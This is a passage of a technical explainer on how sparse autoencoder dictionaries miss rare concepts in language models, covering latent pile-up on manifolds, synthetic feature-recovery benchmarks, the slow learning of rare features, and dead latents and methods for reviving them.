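In the best dictionary, adding one more latent would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. The number of latents for feature i, nᵢ, is therefore proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency. Because pᵢ falls with rank as i^(−(1+α)), nᵢ falls as i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). How latents are divided between common and rare features as the dictionary grows depends on whether this last exponent is below −1.

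If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the number of latents. If β is smaller than α, the sum of the nᵢ converges, so a few common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The number of features found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds about five times as many features.

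In the simulation that found 3 million features with 100 million latents, one feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete, with α = 0.5. A hand calculation with β = 0.05 also gives about 3 million. When the manifold already has nearly 100 million latents, adding one more reduces the loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the manifold's frequency. Using that latent for the discrete feature of rank *i* reduces the loss by i^(−1.5) times the same frequency. The two reductions are equal at a rank of about 3 million, so a latent reduces the loss more by covering another slice of the manifold than by representing any rarer feature.

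### What a pile-up does to the 1/N rule

If many latents represent the same common features like this, the number of alive latents is larger than the number of concepts the dictionary covers. In the simulation, it is about 33 times as large. The same calculation gives only about 0.6 million features for the 11.7 million alive latents in the largest Claude dictionary.

In the pile-up case, the last feature found has a rank proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). Since frequency falls with rank i as i^(−(1+α)), the threshold frequency falls as N^(−(1+β)).

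| | α below β | β below α (pile-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Removable loss falls as | N^(−α) | N^(−β) |
| Features found grow as | N | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Threshold frequency falls as | N^(−(1+α)) | N^(−(1+β)) |

With β = 0.05, a pile-up would make the threshold fall by a factor of 11 for every tenfold increase in latents, which is almost exactly the 1/N rule. A pile-up would therefore also make the three Claude 3 Sonnet curves roughly overlap, so their overlap is little evidence against one. But a pile-up does raise the threshold. In the simulation, the rarest feature found is about 190 times as common as the rarest one that 100 million latents could have reached without the manifold.

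A bound on the total loss reduction explains why the threshold falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of latents. Suppose that the loss reductions from different features add up, and that each further latent on a feature reduces the loss by less than the one before. In the best possible dictionary, every latent reduces the loss by at least as much as a latent for a left-out feature would, since otherwise swapping them would lower the loss. If a latent for the left-out feature would reduce the loss by c, the N latents together reduce it by at least N × c. They can't reduce it by more than T, the whole loss without a dictionary, so c is at most T/N. Any feature that would reduce the loss by more than T/N must therefore have a latent, however finely the dictionary tiles its manifolds.

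For the 2,304-dimensional example with λ = 5, T is at most about 2,304. Including a feature of strength 12, a quarter of the typical activation length, lowers the loss by about 90 on each token where it appears, so the best dictionary would include it at any frequency above about 26/N. This bound is much looser than the measured threshold, but it requires no assumptions about Zipf's law or the shape of the features.

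An auditor could use something like the 1/N rule to judge whether a concept of known frequency and strength has a latent. The rule would not be enough to estimate what share of the model's features the dictionary has found, because the auditor would also have to divide by the number of latents per feature, which nobody has measured across a whole dictionary.

Combinations of features, like manifolds, can make latents outnumber concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a model with three colour features and three shape features. A small dictionary could learn six latents, but a large one might learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". As on the circle, one combined latent has a lower penalty than two separate ones. The paper also compared two GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger one, 657 latents had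 no close match in the smaller, and the other 879 mostly refined or recombined what the smaller one had already learned. At this small scale, most of the added capacity went to new directions, though some of those could themselves be combinations.

### Whether real dictionaries pile up

Whether latents pile up on one manifold depends on α and β, and Michaud and colleagues don't know either value for a real model. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire, and found that frequency fell with rank as a power of −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They took this to mean that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is −(1+α), which would make α about −0.3 to −0.4 and rule out a pile-up. However, latents that share one manifold all fire at similar rates, so a pile-up would itself flatten the measured slope. The measurements are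 therefore weak evidence about whether a pile-up occurs.

Michaud and colleagues' estimate of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss had not levelled off at 10,000 latents, and β was around 0.05. When they also varied the strength of the feature between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along it. A likely reason is that a latent fires when a weighted sum crosses a fixed level, so a strong input in a neighbouring direction can activate it as much as a weaker input in its own. They consider this levelling-off probably the strongest argument against a pile-up of latents in practice. Varying the strength also fits Chris Olah's argument, in Anthropic's July 2024 notes, that if a multidimensional feature is linear, each point on it should extend into a ray as the feature gets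 stronger.

They also looked for crowding directly, since latents that tile one small manifold should point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour, though in some of the dictionaries between 10 and 100 latents had one with a cosine similarity above 0.97. When the team examined these in one dictionary, the neighbours were all dead. Latents for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

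Evidence from 2026 points more towards tiling. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of dictionary on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested how many latents it takes to rebuild known manifolds, such as those for years, colours and days of the week. Accuracy kept improving well past the number of latents that the manifold's dimensions would require. For years, most dictionaries had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that tracked the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, in which several partly redundant latents share each region of a manifold. It counts against the plateau seen in the toy experiments. But all their dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, so the results don't show whether the surplus of latents keeps growing with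 dictionary size, as a pile-up requires.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries to fit the rate at which reconstruction error falls with dictionary size at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, that rate is the smaller of α and β, so a single value isn't enough to tell which one it is. Across the 9B model's layers, a measure of how curved the activations are accounted for 93% of the variation in the rate. All layers process the same text, so differences between them are hard to attribute to how often concepts occur. This suggests that geometry, and so β, sets the rate.

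The evidence for this suggestion is weak. Different layers may represent different features with different frequencies. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, and the larger dictionaries had different training budgets. In a controlled experiment on artificial manifolds, curvature mainly set the error that remained at the largest size, while the number of dimensions set how fast error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature may therefore predict this rate in Gemma mostly because a high remaining error makes the measured slope look flatter.

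Sparse dictionaries now seem likely to waste some latents on manifolds, but it has not been shown that this waste keeps growing with dictionary size. One test would be to count the latents that respond to a known manifold, such as the days of the week, in Gemma Scope dictionaries of increasing size. A count that rises in proportion to dictionary size would mean that latents keep accumulating on the manifold, while a count that levels off would mean that the additional latents go elsewhere.

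These arguments all concern the dictionary with the lowest loss, which training may not find. Rare features may also take longer to learn than a training run allows. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 dictionaries on artificial features, some of which occur only together with others. In theory, merging two such features gives the lowest loss. None of the dictionaries merged the features, and none recovered them all. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents typically pointed well away from the true features, and about ten times too many latents fired on each input.

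## Tests where the true concepts are known in advance

Plascencia's test used artificial features, so Plascencia could check every one of them against the dictionary. Nobody has a complete list of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so if a London borough has no latent, the model may have no direction for it either. We can count a miss only if we know that the model has the feature. Recall is hard to measure for a similar reason, since it requires knowing every occurrence of the feature.

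Experimenters know the true concepts in advance when they generate the activations themselves. They choose a list of directions, one for each feature, and give each a frequency. For each sample, which stands in for one token, they randomly draw which features are present and how strong each one is, then add up the corresponding directions, scaled by strength. They train the SAE only on these sums, then compare its latents with the list.

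### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard data set with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature is present in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%, with about 34 present at once. About two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only when its parent does. Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would for a single animal. Some features also tend to occur together. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

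One measure of success pairs each latent's direction with a different true feature to maximise total cosine similarity, then averages the similarities. A perfect match scores 1, but unrelated directions also score above 0, because with this many directions in 768 dimensions, the average feature has a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.15 by chance.

The other measure, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a latent with 80% precision and 90% recall scores about 0.85.

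Both measures average over a dictionary's latents, so they reflect the quality of those latents but don't count missed features. A dictionary with perfect latents for the 4,096 most common features would score 1 on both, even though it lacks the other 12,288. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses exactly this dictionary as its perfect reference.

Even on quality, no design came close to perfect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE. The Matryoshka type scored best on both measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but it reconstructed the activations poorly. In this type, the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on must each reconstruct the activation by themselves. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both measures. Two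 widely used designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, fell in between and were nearly equal.

Logistic regression, trained on the activations with the true labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information, but the dictionaries failed to separate it out.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, most designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better but its latents got worse, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations. When they let the strength of each feature vary more, all five designs found the directions more accurately but had lower F1 scores, probably because faint occurrences are hard to tell from interference. An auditor's latent could therefore point in the right direction and still miss weak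 occurrences.

These results are averages over latents, so they don't show how recovery depends on how common a feature is. Chanin assumes that a dictionary of 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. That is probably an oversimplification, since the small dictionaries in *Position* missed many of the most common features but found some rare ones.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

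Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) looked at feature frequency in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present in each sample. They then trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, enough for each feature to have its own, with about 20 active per sample.

In the simpler of their two settings, all features were equally common. Three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The best match in a random dictionary of this size would typically have a similarity of about a third. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. It keeps a fixed number of latents for every sample, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues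 think the stricter rule makes it harder for training to settle on another solution.

In the more realistic setting, feature frequencies ranged from about 6 in 100 samples down to 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but fewer of the most common ones.

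A dictionary can miss many features and still look good because features vary so much in frequency. In this setting, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. If TopK recovered exactly that 43%, the 1,800 or so features it missed would make up just over 1% of occurrences. Missing them would barely affect the training loss, and an auditor who judged the dictionary by its explained variance would barely notice.

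On the same assumption, we estimate that recovery stopped at a frequency of about 9 × 10⁻⁴ for TopK and 3 × 10⁻² for the other three designs. The 1/N rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet measurements gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 3,200 latents, so the threshold for TopK was about three times the predicted value and the thresholds for the others were roughly a hundred times it. The design of the SAE can apparently matter far more than a moderate change in its size. The test did not include the older penalty-based design used for the Claude dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether they were close to the best possible threshold.

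### Longer tails and larger dictionaries

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the number of true features and how unequal their frequencies were, from all equal to following Zipf's law. The data had 768 dimensions and an average of 60 features present per sample, and each dictionary had as many latents as there were true features. The table gives the average cosine similarity between paired latents and features for the standard penalty-based SAE and for TopK.

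| True features | Standard, equal | Standard, Zipf | TopK, equal | TopK, Zipf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Scores below about 0.2 are close to chance. The standard SAE did very badly with a Zipf tail, even at the smallest size. Both designs also got worse as the number of features grew, even though the number of latents grew too.

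For TopK, though, the long tail raised the score at the two larger sizes, plausibly because the common features had more examples. With 9,216 equally common features, each appears about 6,500 times in the million training samples. Under Zipf's law, the hundredth most common feature appears about 60,000 times, so the dictionary can at least learn the common features well, which raises the average. If this is the reason, the higher score is not evidence that the dictionary learned the rare features well.

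Which design does better also depends on how often each feature occurs. At 9,216 features, the standard SAE was far ahead when all features were equally common and far behind when their frequencies followed Zipf's law. Choi and colleagues suggest that such differences in the data explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether SAEs recover true features. *Position*, for example, reports a score of 0.97 for TopK on data with only 16 equally common features in 8 dimensions.

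Choi and colleagues also tested a method that drops the encoder and solves a small optimisation problem for each sample to find the few latents that best rebuild it. It recovered nearly all the features in all 16 combinations of size and tail, including the hardest, where the rarest feature appears only about 500 times in the training data. So the data contained enough information to find the rare features, and SAEs missed them because of the way they learn. However, on real activations, dictionaries trained with the new method from different random starts agreed with each other less than the synthetic results would suggest.

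### Checking the scores used on real models

Researchers can also use known answers to check whether the scores they use on real models are meaningful. One such score is the agreement between dictionaries that differ only in their random start. Across the tests of Choi and colleagues, this agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. This supports placing more trust in a latent that appears in several runs. It is much weaker evidence about coverage, because two dictionaries can agree perfectly and both lack the same rare features.

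Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on the 16,384-feature data and compared their true quality with their scores on three standard benchmarks. One benchmark, spurious correlation removal, measures how well switching off a few latents removes a bias from a classifier. At its usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than the perfect reference dictionary.

Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a handful of latents, followed true quality much better but saturated early. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single common features was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, while the similarity between the dictionaries' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary can therefore get a near-perfect probing score even if its latents point well away from the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar weakness on real models, where dictionaries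 with partly random weights scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

### Photographs with human labels

Human labels also provide known answers, and they allow tests on a real model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses bird photographs that people have labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or back colour. The study runs the photographs through image models such as CLIP, trains dictionaries on the activations, and looks for the latents whose firings best match each attribute. It allows up to three latents per attribute, so an attribute split across latents doesn't count as missing.

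A TopK dictionary with 256 latents had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, a rare attribute. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the best-matching latents showed a bird with purple underparts. The study attributes this to the attribute's rarity, which is plausible, but this is one example and the study doesn't report how often the attribute occurs. The dictionary also had fewer latents than there were attributes, so some attributes would have lacked their own latent even if all of them were common.

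Human labels also contain mistakes and awkward distinctions. For orange upperparts, three of the four top photographs showed birds that were orange underneath, so the latents had picked up the colour but not its place on the body. For striped breasts, one of the top photographs was clearly mislabelled. An auditor relying on such labels would wrongly count some misses.

A stricter test in the same study uses an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checks whether the latents matched to that attribute respond. Untrained dictionaries, which serve as a negative control, scored close to zero. As TopK dictionaries trained on CLIP's activations grew, their match with human labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries may therefore seem to cover some attributes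 that their latents only correlate with.

### How far these tests reach

The largest Claude dictionary starts to miss concepts at a frequency of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁸, and all of the artificial features are more common than that. The table compares the rarest feature in each test with this threshold. For Choi and colleagues, it uses the longest tail and largest feature list.

| Test | Latents | Rarest feature | Multiple of the Claude threshold |
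|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 4,096 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,900 |
| Choi and colleagues | 12,288 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,700 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 37 |

These tests can't show where the detection limit of a large dictionary lies, but they are good evidence that SAEs tend to learn common features first and can miss features even when they have room for them.

The dictionaries are also much smaller than Claude's, though this gap matters less if detection depends on the product of frequency and dictionary size. But the 1/N rule fails on the 16,384-feature data. Every feature is at least twice as common as the rule's threshold of 1/4,096 (2.4 × 10⁻⁴), yet 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent. The rule fails because the data has so many features of similar, fairly high frequency. It could also fail in a language model that has many more features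 at some frequency than Zipf's law predicts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty, because the features are straight directions by construction. They argue that a design that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the artificial data is easier than real data in every respect, and some of it may not be. Two random directions overlap by about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. With 20 features of equal strength present in 100 dimensions, as in Korznikov and colleagues' data, the combined interference on any one feature is about 45% of its strength. In the 768-dimensional benchmark it is about 21%, and it would be about the same in Gemma 2 2B with 100 features present. The failures in 100 dimensions may therefore overstate the problem for real models.

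These tests barely cover the ways rarity makes detection harder. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of its feature's occurrences and falsely on one in 10,000 other samples. About 82% of its firings would be correct for the rarest benchmark feature, but fewer than 0.1% would be correct for a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens.

The number of examples also differs. The benchmark's rarest feature appears about 100,000 times in its 200 million training samples. It would take more than a trillion tokens for a concept at the Claude threshold to appear as often.

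A direct test of the 1/N rule would not need such extreme frequencies. Researchers could train dictionaries of several sizes on the same set of known features, with frequencies extending well below one divided by the largest size. They could then plot the share of features recovered against frequency times size, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature that occurs once per million samples would appear 1,000 times in a billion samples. At the speed Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report, training a dictionary of 4,096 latents on that much data would take less than two hours on a single GPU.

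## Training data, slow learning and dead latents

A dictionary can lack a latent for a rare concept because it is too small. Every latent then lowers the loss more by representing something else, so even perfect training would leave the concept out. A dictionary can also lack one because training ended before an available latent came to represent the concept. A larger dictionary fixes the first problem but may do little for the second.

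The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary probably had both problems. Its threshold was about 8.5 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the 1/N rule gives 3 × 10⁻⁸ if every latent had been alive, and this gap looks like a failure of learning. The smallest dictionary had almost no unused latents, so its threshold seems to be limited more by its size.

### How many examples a rare concept gets

A concept of frequency f appears about f × T times in T tokens of training text. Google trained its Gemma Scope dictionary of 524,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B on 8 billion tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

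| Concept frequency | Training tokens | Expected examples | Similarity to the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 8 billion | 800 | 0.94 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 40 billion | 4,000 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8 billion | 8 | 0.27 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 40 billion | 40 | 0.53 |

The last column is a rough guide to how closely that many examples can recover a concept's direction. Suppose someone marked every token on which the concept occurs, subtracted the average activation from the activation at each of these tokens, and averaged the results. Suppose also that each of these activations contains 100 other features, all as strong as the concept and at right angles to its direction. With n examples, the cosine similarity between the average and the true direction is about 1/√(1 + 100/n).

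The lack of labels makes the task harder for an SAE, but its other latents help by already accounting for much of the background. If they account for 65% of it, 40 examples give a similarity of 0.73, which is below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues required to count a feature as recovered. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would therefore be hard to learn from 40 billion tokens, even if the SAE had a spare latent.

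Templeton and colleagues infer that training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. This assumes that each feature needs a fixed number of examples, which nobody has measured for a real model. If the 1/N rule holds for the GPT-4 dictionary, which had about 15 million alive latents, a concept at its detection threshold appeared about 2,700 times in training. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need 2.7 trillion tokens to appear as often, which is more than the entire training text of OLMo-7B.

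### Why rare features learn slowly

Take one latent whose feature is present on a share ρ of tokens, always with strength 1, and suppose that the latent already fires on exactly those tokens. Its direction d still has to turn towards the feature's true direction d\*. Each example pulls d towards d\* in proportion to the gap that remains, but training averages the pull over all tokens, and tokens without the feature contribute nothing. With a step size of η, the gap after one more step is

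(1 − ηρ)(d − d\*)

Closing most of the gap takes about 1/(ηρ) steps, so a feature ten times rarer needs ten times as many steps. A higher learning rate η would speed this up, but if η is too large, the directions of common features overshoot further at every step, so the common features limit how fast the dictionary can learn the rare ones.

Learning a rarer feature takes more steps, but each step contains proportionally fewer examples of it, so the total number of examples needed is the same at any frequency. This supports the assumption behind Templeton and colleagues' inference, at least for plain gradient descent.

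*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves a version of this for a whole dictionary. If the frequencies of K features fall with their rank i as i^(−α), the slowest direction takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest to close the same fraction of its gap. With K = 16,384 and α = 1 (Zipf's law), that is at least 16,384 times as long.

Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This only partly offsets the small gradients of rare features. Near the solution, the typical size of a gradient comes mostly from noise, which scales with √ρ, while the useful part of the gradient scales with ρ. After the division, the useful part still scales with √ρ. The paper shows that the condition number, which measures how much slower the slowest direction learns than the fastest, is still at least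 K^(α/2), which is 128 in the same example.

Adam scales each update by a divisor that includes a small constant. If that constant is larger than a rare feature's gradients, much of the benefit of the scaling disappears. Gao and colleagues had to lower it to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ because averaging over large batches made the gradients very small.

The gap is wider for a production model. A feature that occurs on one token in ten is more than a million times as common as a concept at the largest Claude dictionary's threshold, so the concept is learned about 1,100 times more slowly, even with Adam. These figures also assume that each latent already fires on the right tokens, but in practice the encoder has to learn when each latent should fire while the decoder learns its direction.

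Under Adam, the number of steps grows with 1/√ρ. If the rarest concept a dictionary covers has a frequency near 1/N, the text required would grow only with √N. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew at a similar rate, as N^0.6 for GPT-2 small and N^0.65 for GPT-4. The match could be a coincidence, because they judged convergence by reconstruction error, which depends mostly on common features, and the best learning rate also fell as dictionaries grew.

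Gao and colleagues point out that training text can't keep growing this slowly relative to dictionary size. At an exponent of 0.65, a dictionary with ten times as many latents trains on only 4.5 times as much text, so each latent fires on average less than half as many times during training. If this continued, the latents would eventually have almost nothing to learn from. Training of the 16-million-latent dictionary stopped before convergence for lack of computing power.

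### A learning rule that cancels the frequency factor

BeFOND, the training method introduced in the same paper as the proof, divides the update to each latent's direction by the latent's expected firing rate. The gap then shrinks as fast for a rare feature as for a common one. The correction is exact when the expected pattern of firing, including which latents fire together, matches the actual one.

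BeFOND also has no encoder. It finds each token's active latents in repeated steps, in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. If one latent already explains part of the input, there is less reason for an overlapping latent to be active.

One test used the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, one for each feature. Every feature appears at least about 100,000 times in training, so neither the dictionary's size nor a shortage of examples can explain a miss. The F1 score in the table is an average over the rarest quarter of the true features, so missed features lower it. The last two columns show versions of three designs trained with measures to keep latents alive.

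| Design | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1 with measures | Dead with measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Penalty-based | 0.52 | 149 | | |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 2 | | |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 or 1 | | |

The low scores in the first column reflect limits of learning, almost by construction. Matching pursuit did well here, although it scored poorly with the smaller dictionaries in the original benchmark. This suggests that the ranking of designs depends on the number of latents available.

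Some of BeFOND's advantage probably comes from the learning rule. Another method that finds the active latents in repeated steps, but learns its directions with Adam, scored 0.73. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule. The benchmark is also fairly easy for ordinary training, since its most common feature is only 800 times as common as its rarest.

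The results on a real model are harder to interpret. A BeFOND dictionary with 524,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, trained on about 6 million tokens, matched the Gemma Scope dictionary of the same size, which was trained on 8 billion. The comparison used 113 classification tasks, such as detecting a topic, and measured how accurately the best single latent performed each one.

This provides little information about rare concepts. Under the 1/N rule, the threshold for that dictionary is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a concept that rare appears about 11 times in 6 million tokens and about 15,000 times in 8 billion. An ordinary BatchTopK dictionary also matched the Gemma Scope score, 0.773, after 50 million tokens, and BeFOND reached 0.789 with the same amount. The score therefore seems to level off early for several methods, and most of the 8 billion tokens may have gone into training latents that these tasks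 never use.

BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long per token as BatchTopK. At 524,000 latents, the first million tokens took 989 seconds on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. At those speeds, 8 billion tokens would take about three months instead of six and a half days. The slower speed matters for rare concepts because, although BeFOND can make better use of each example, it has no examples of a concept that is missing from the text.

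### When more data stops helping

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with dictionaries trained on 500 million, using four dictionary designs and three language models. Reconstruction was modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and generally very close with 25 or 50 million.

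The latents took longer to stabilise. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the 500-million-token dictionary and counted the two as the same only if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents matched after training on 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. A larger share matched with the older penalty-based design, rising from 28% to 47%.

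More data would probably not bring these figures to 100%, since dictionaries trained on the same data with different random starts also disagree. The study doesn't sort latents by how often they fire, so it gives no direct evidence about rare ones. In the BatchTopK runs, however, at least 80 latents fired per token, so even with 5 million tokens, each latent in a dictionary of 16,384 fired about 24,000 times on average. If latents with that many examples still change with more data, rare ones are unlikely to have stabilised.

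### How latents die

A latent that never fires doesn't affect the reconstruction, and neither does a small change to its weights. Training therefore has no signal to correct the latent, so it stays dead unless something else changes.

Many latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to activations that have a large, nearly constant part. Write μ for the average activation and w for a latent's encoder vector. The encoder's output before the cut-off at zero is

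w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token, so if it is strongly negative, the total cannot rise above zero for any token. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. At the start of training, the share of latents that can never rise above zero is about Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost no dead latents at γ = 1 and 30% at γ = 8, the value in one layer of the protein model ESM3. The share approaches 50% as γ becomes very large.

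Designs that keep only the strongest latents can leave many more dead, because latents aligned with the average activation μ are always selected. Subtracting μ removes the cause. It cut the share of dead latents at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In ESM3, a dictionary of 2,048 latents trained this way captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an ordinary one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

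This cause matters less for language models. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried, but Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they trained a much larger dictionary, with 2 million latents, on GPT-2 small without countermeasures. Dictionary size probably explains the difference. Gao and colleagues' design keeps only 32 latents per token, so more latents compete for the same few places in a larger dictionary. Large learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also kill latents during training.

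### Bringing latents back

One remedy, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new starting weights that point towards activations the dictionary reconstructs badly. Another, called ghost gradients, builds an extra reconstruction from dead latents so that training can adjust them. Gao and colleagues use a similar method called AuxK. At each step, it uses the 512 dead latents with the strongest response to reconstruct what the live latents missed, and adds the error to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This increases the computation needed for training by about 10%.

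Gao and colleagues used AuxK and initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction. Only 7% of the latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead at the end of training. The dictionary was half the size of the largest Claude dictionary but had more live latents, about 15 million compared with 11.7 million.

AuxK works less well when γ is large because it ignores latents whose output is below zero, which are the ones that a large average activation kills. These latents recover only as the SAE learns the average and subtracts it, which can take longer than any practical training run.

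Keeping latents alive seems to help with rare features. In the 16,384-feature test, the three designs with added measures to keep latents alive scored between 0.59 and 0.85 on the rarest quarter of features, compared with between 0.19 and 0.41 without them. The modified versions also used different sparsity settings and a falling learning rate, so revival may not explain the whole gain. Live latents can also represent the wrong thing. The penalty-based design had only 149 dead latents, fewer than any of the modified versions, but scored 0.52.

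### The detection limit of the test for death

Gao and colleagues, like Templeton and colleagues, count a latent as dead if it does not fire for 10 million tokens. This test would wrongly count a working latent as dead about 45% of the time if the latent fired on 8 × 10⁻⁸ of tokens, which is near the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary. To have a 95% chance of firing at least once during the test, a latent must fire on about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of tokens, if its firings are independent. This frequency is the test's f95, and it is higher than the f50 of the dictionary being tested.

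Mistaking a live latent for a dead one during training does more harm than distorting the count of dead latents, because revival methods act on the mistake. Gao and colleagues resampled their penalty-based dictionaries four times. If each resampling replaced every latent that had not fired in the previous 10 million tokens, a live latent that fires on 8 × 10⁻⁸ of tokens would have a 91% chance of losing its weights at least once. It would then have to relearn its concept from few examples in the remaining training time.

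AuxK is gentler because it only nudges latents. But over 40 billion tokens, the same latent would fire about 3,200 times, and about 1,400 of the gaps between firings would be long enough for it to count as dead. During each of these long gaps, AuxK could pull it towards whatever the dictionary currently reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues describe 10⁻⁷ as in some sense the lowest firing rate this method allows, though they think the small weight on the extra loss may let latents fire even less often.

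A dictionary meant for rarer concepts would therefore need a longer window as well as more latents and more text. To recognise 95% of working latents that fire once in a billion tokens, the test would need a window of about 3 billion tokens. A dead latent would then stay unused for that whole window before any attempt to revive it.

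## When a latent exists but does not fire

An auditor can miss a concept even when the dictionary has a live latent for it, because the latent may not fire on the passages where the concept occurs. Her search of two million tokens for a once-in-a-million concept assumed 75% recall, but some latents have much lower recall. Researchers usually check what a latent means by reading passages on which it fires, so they do not see its misses.

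### Splitting a concept over several latents

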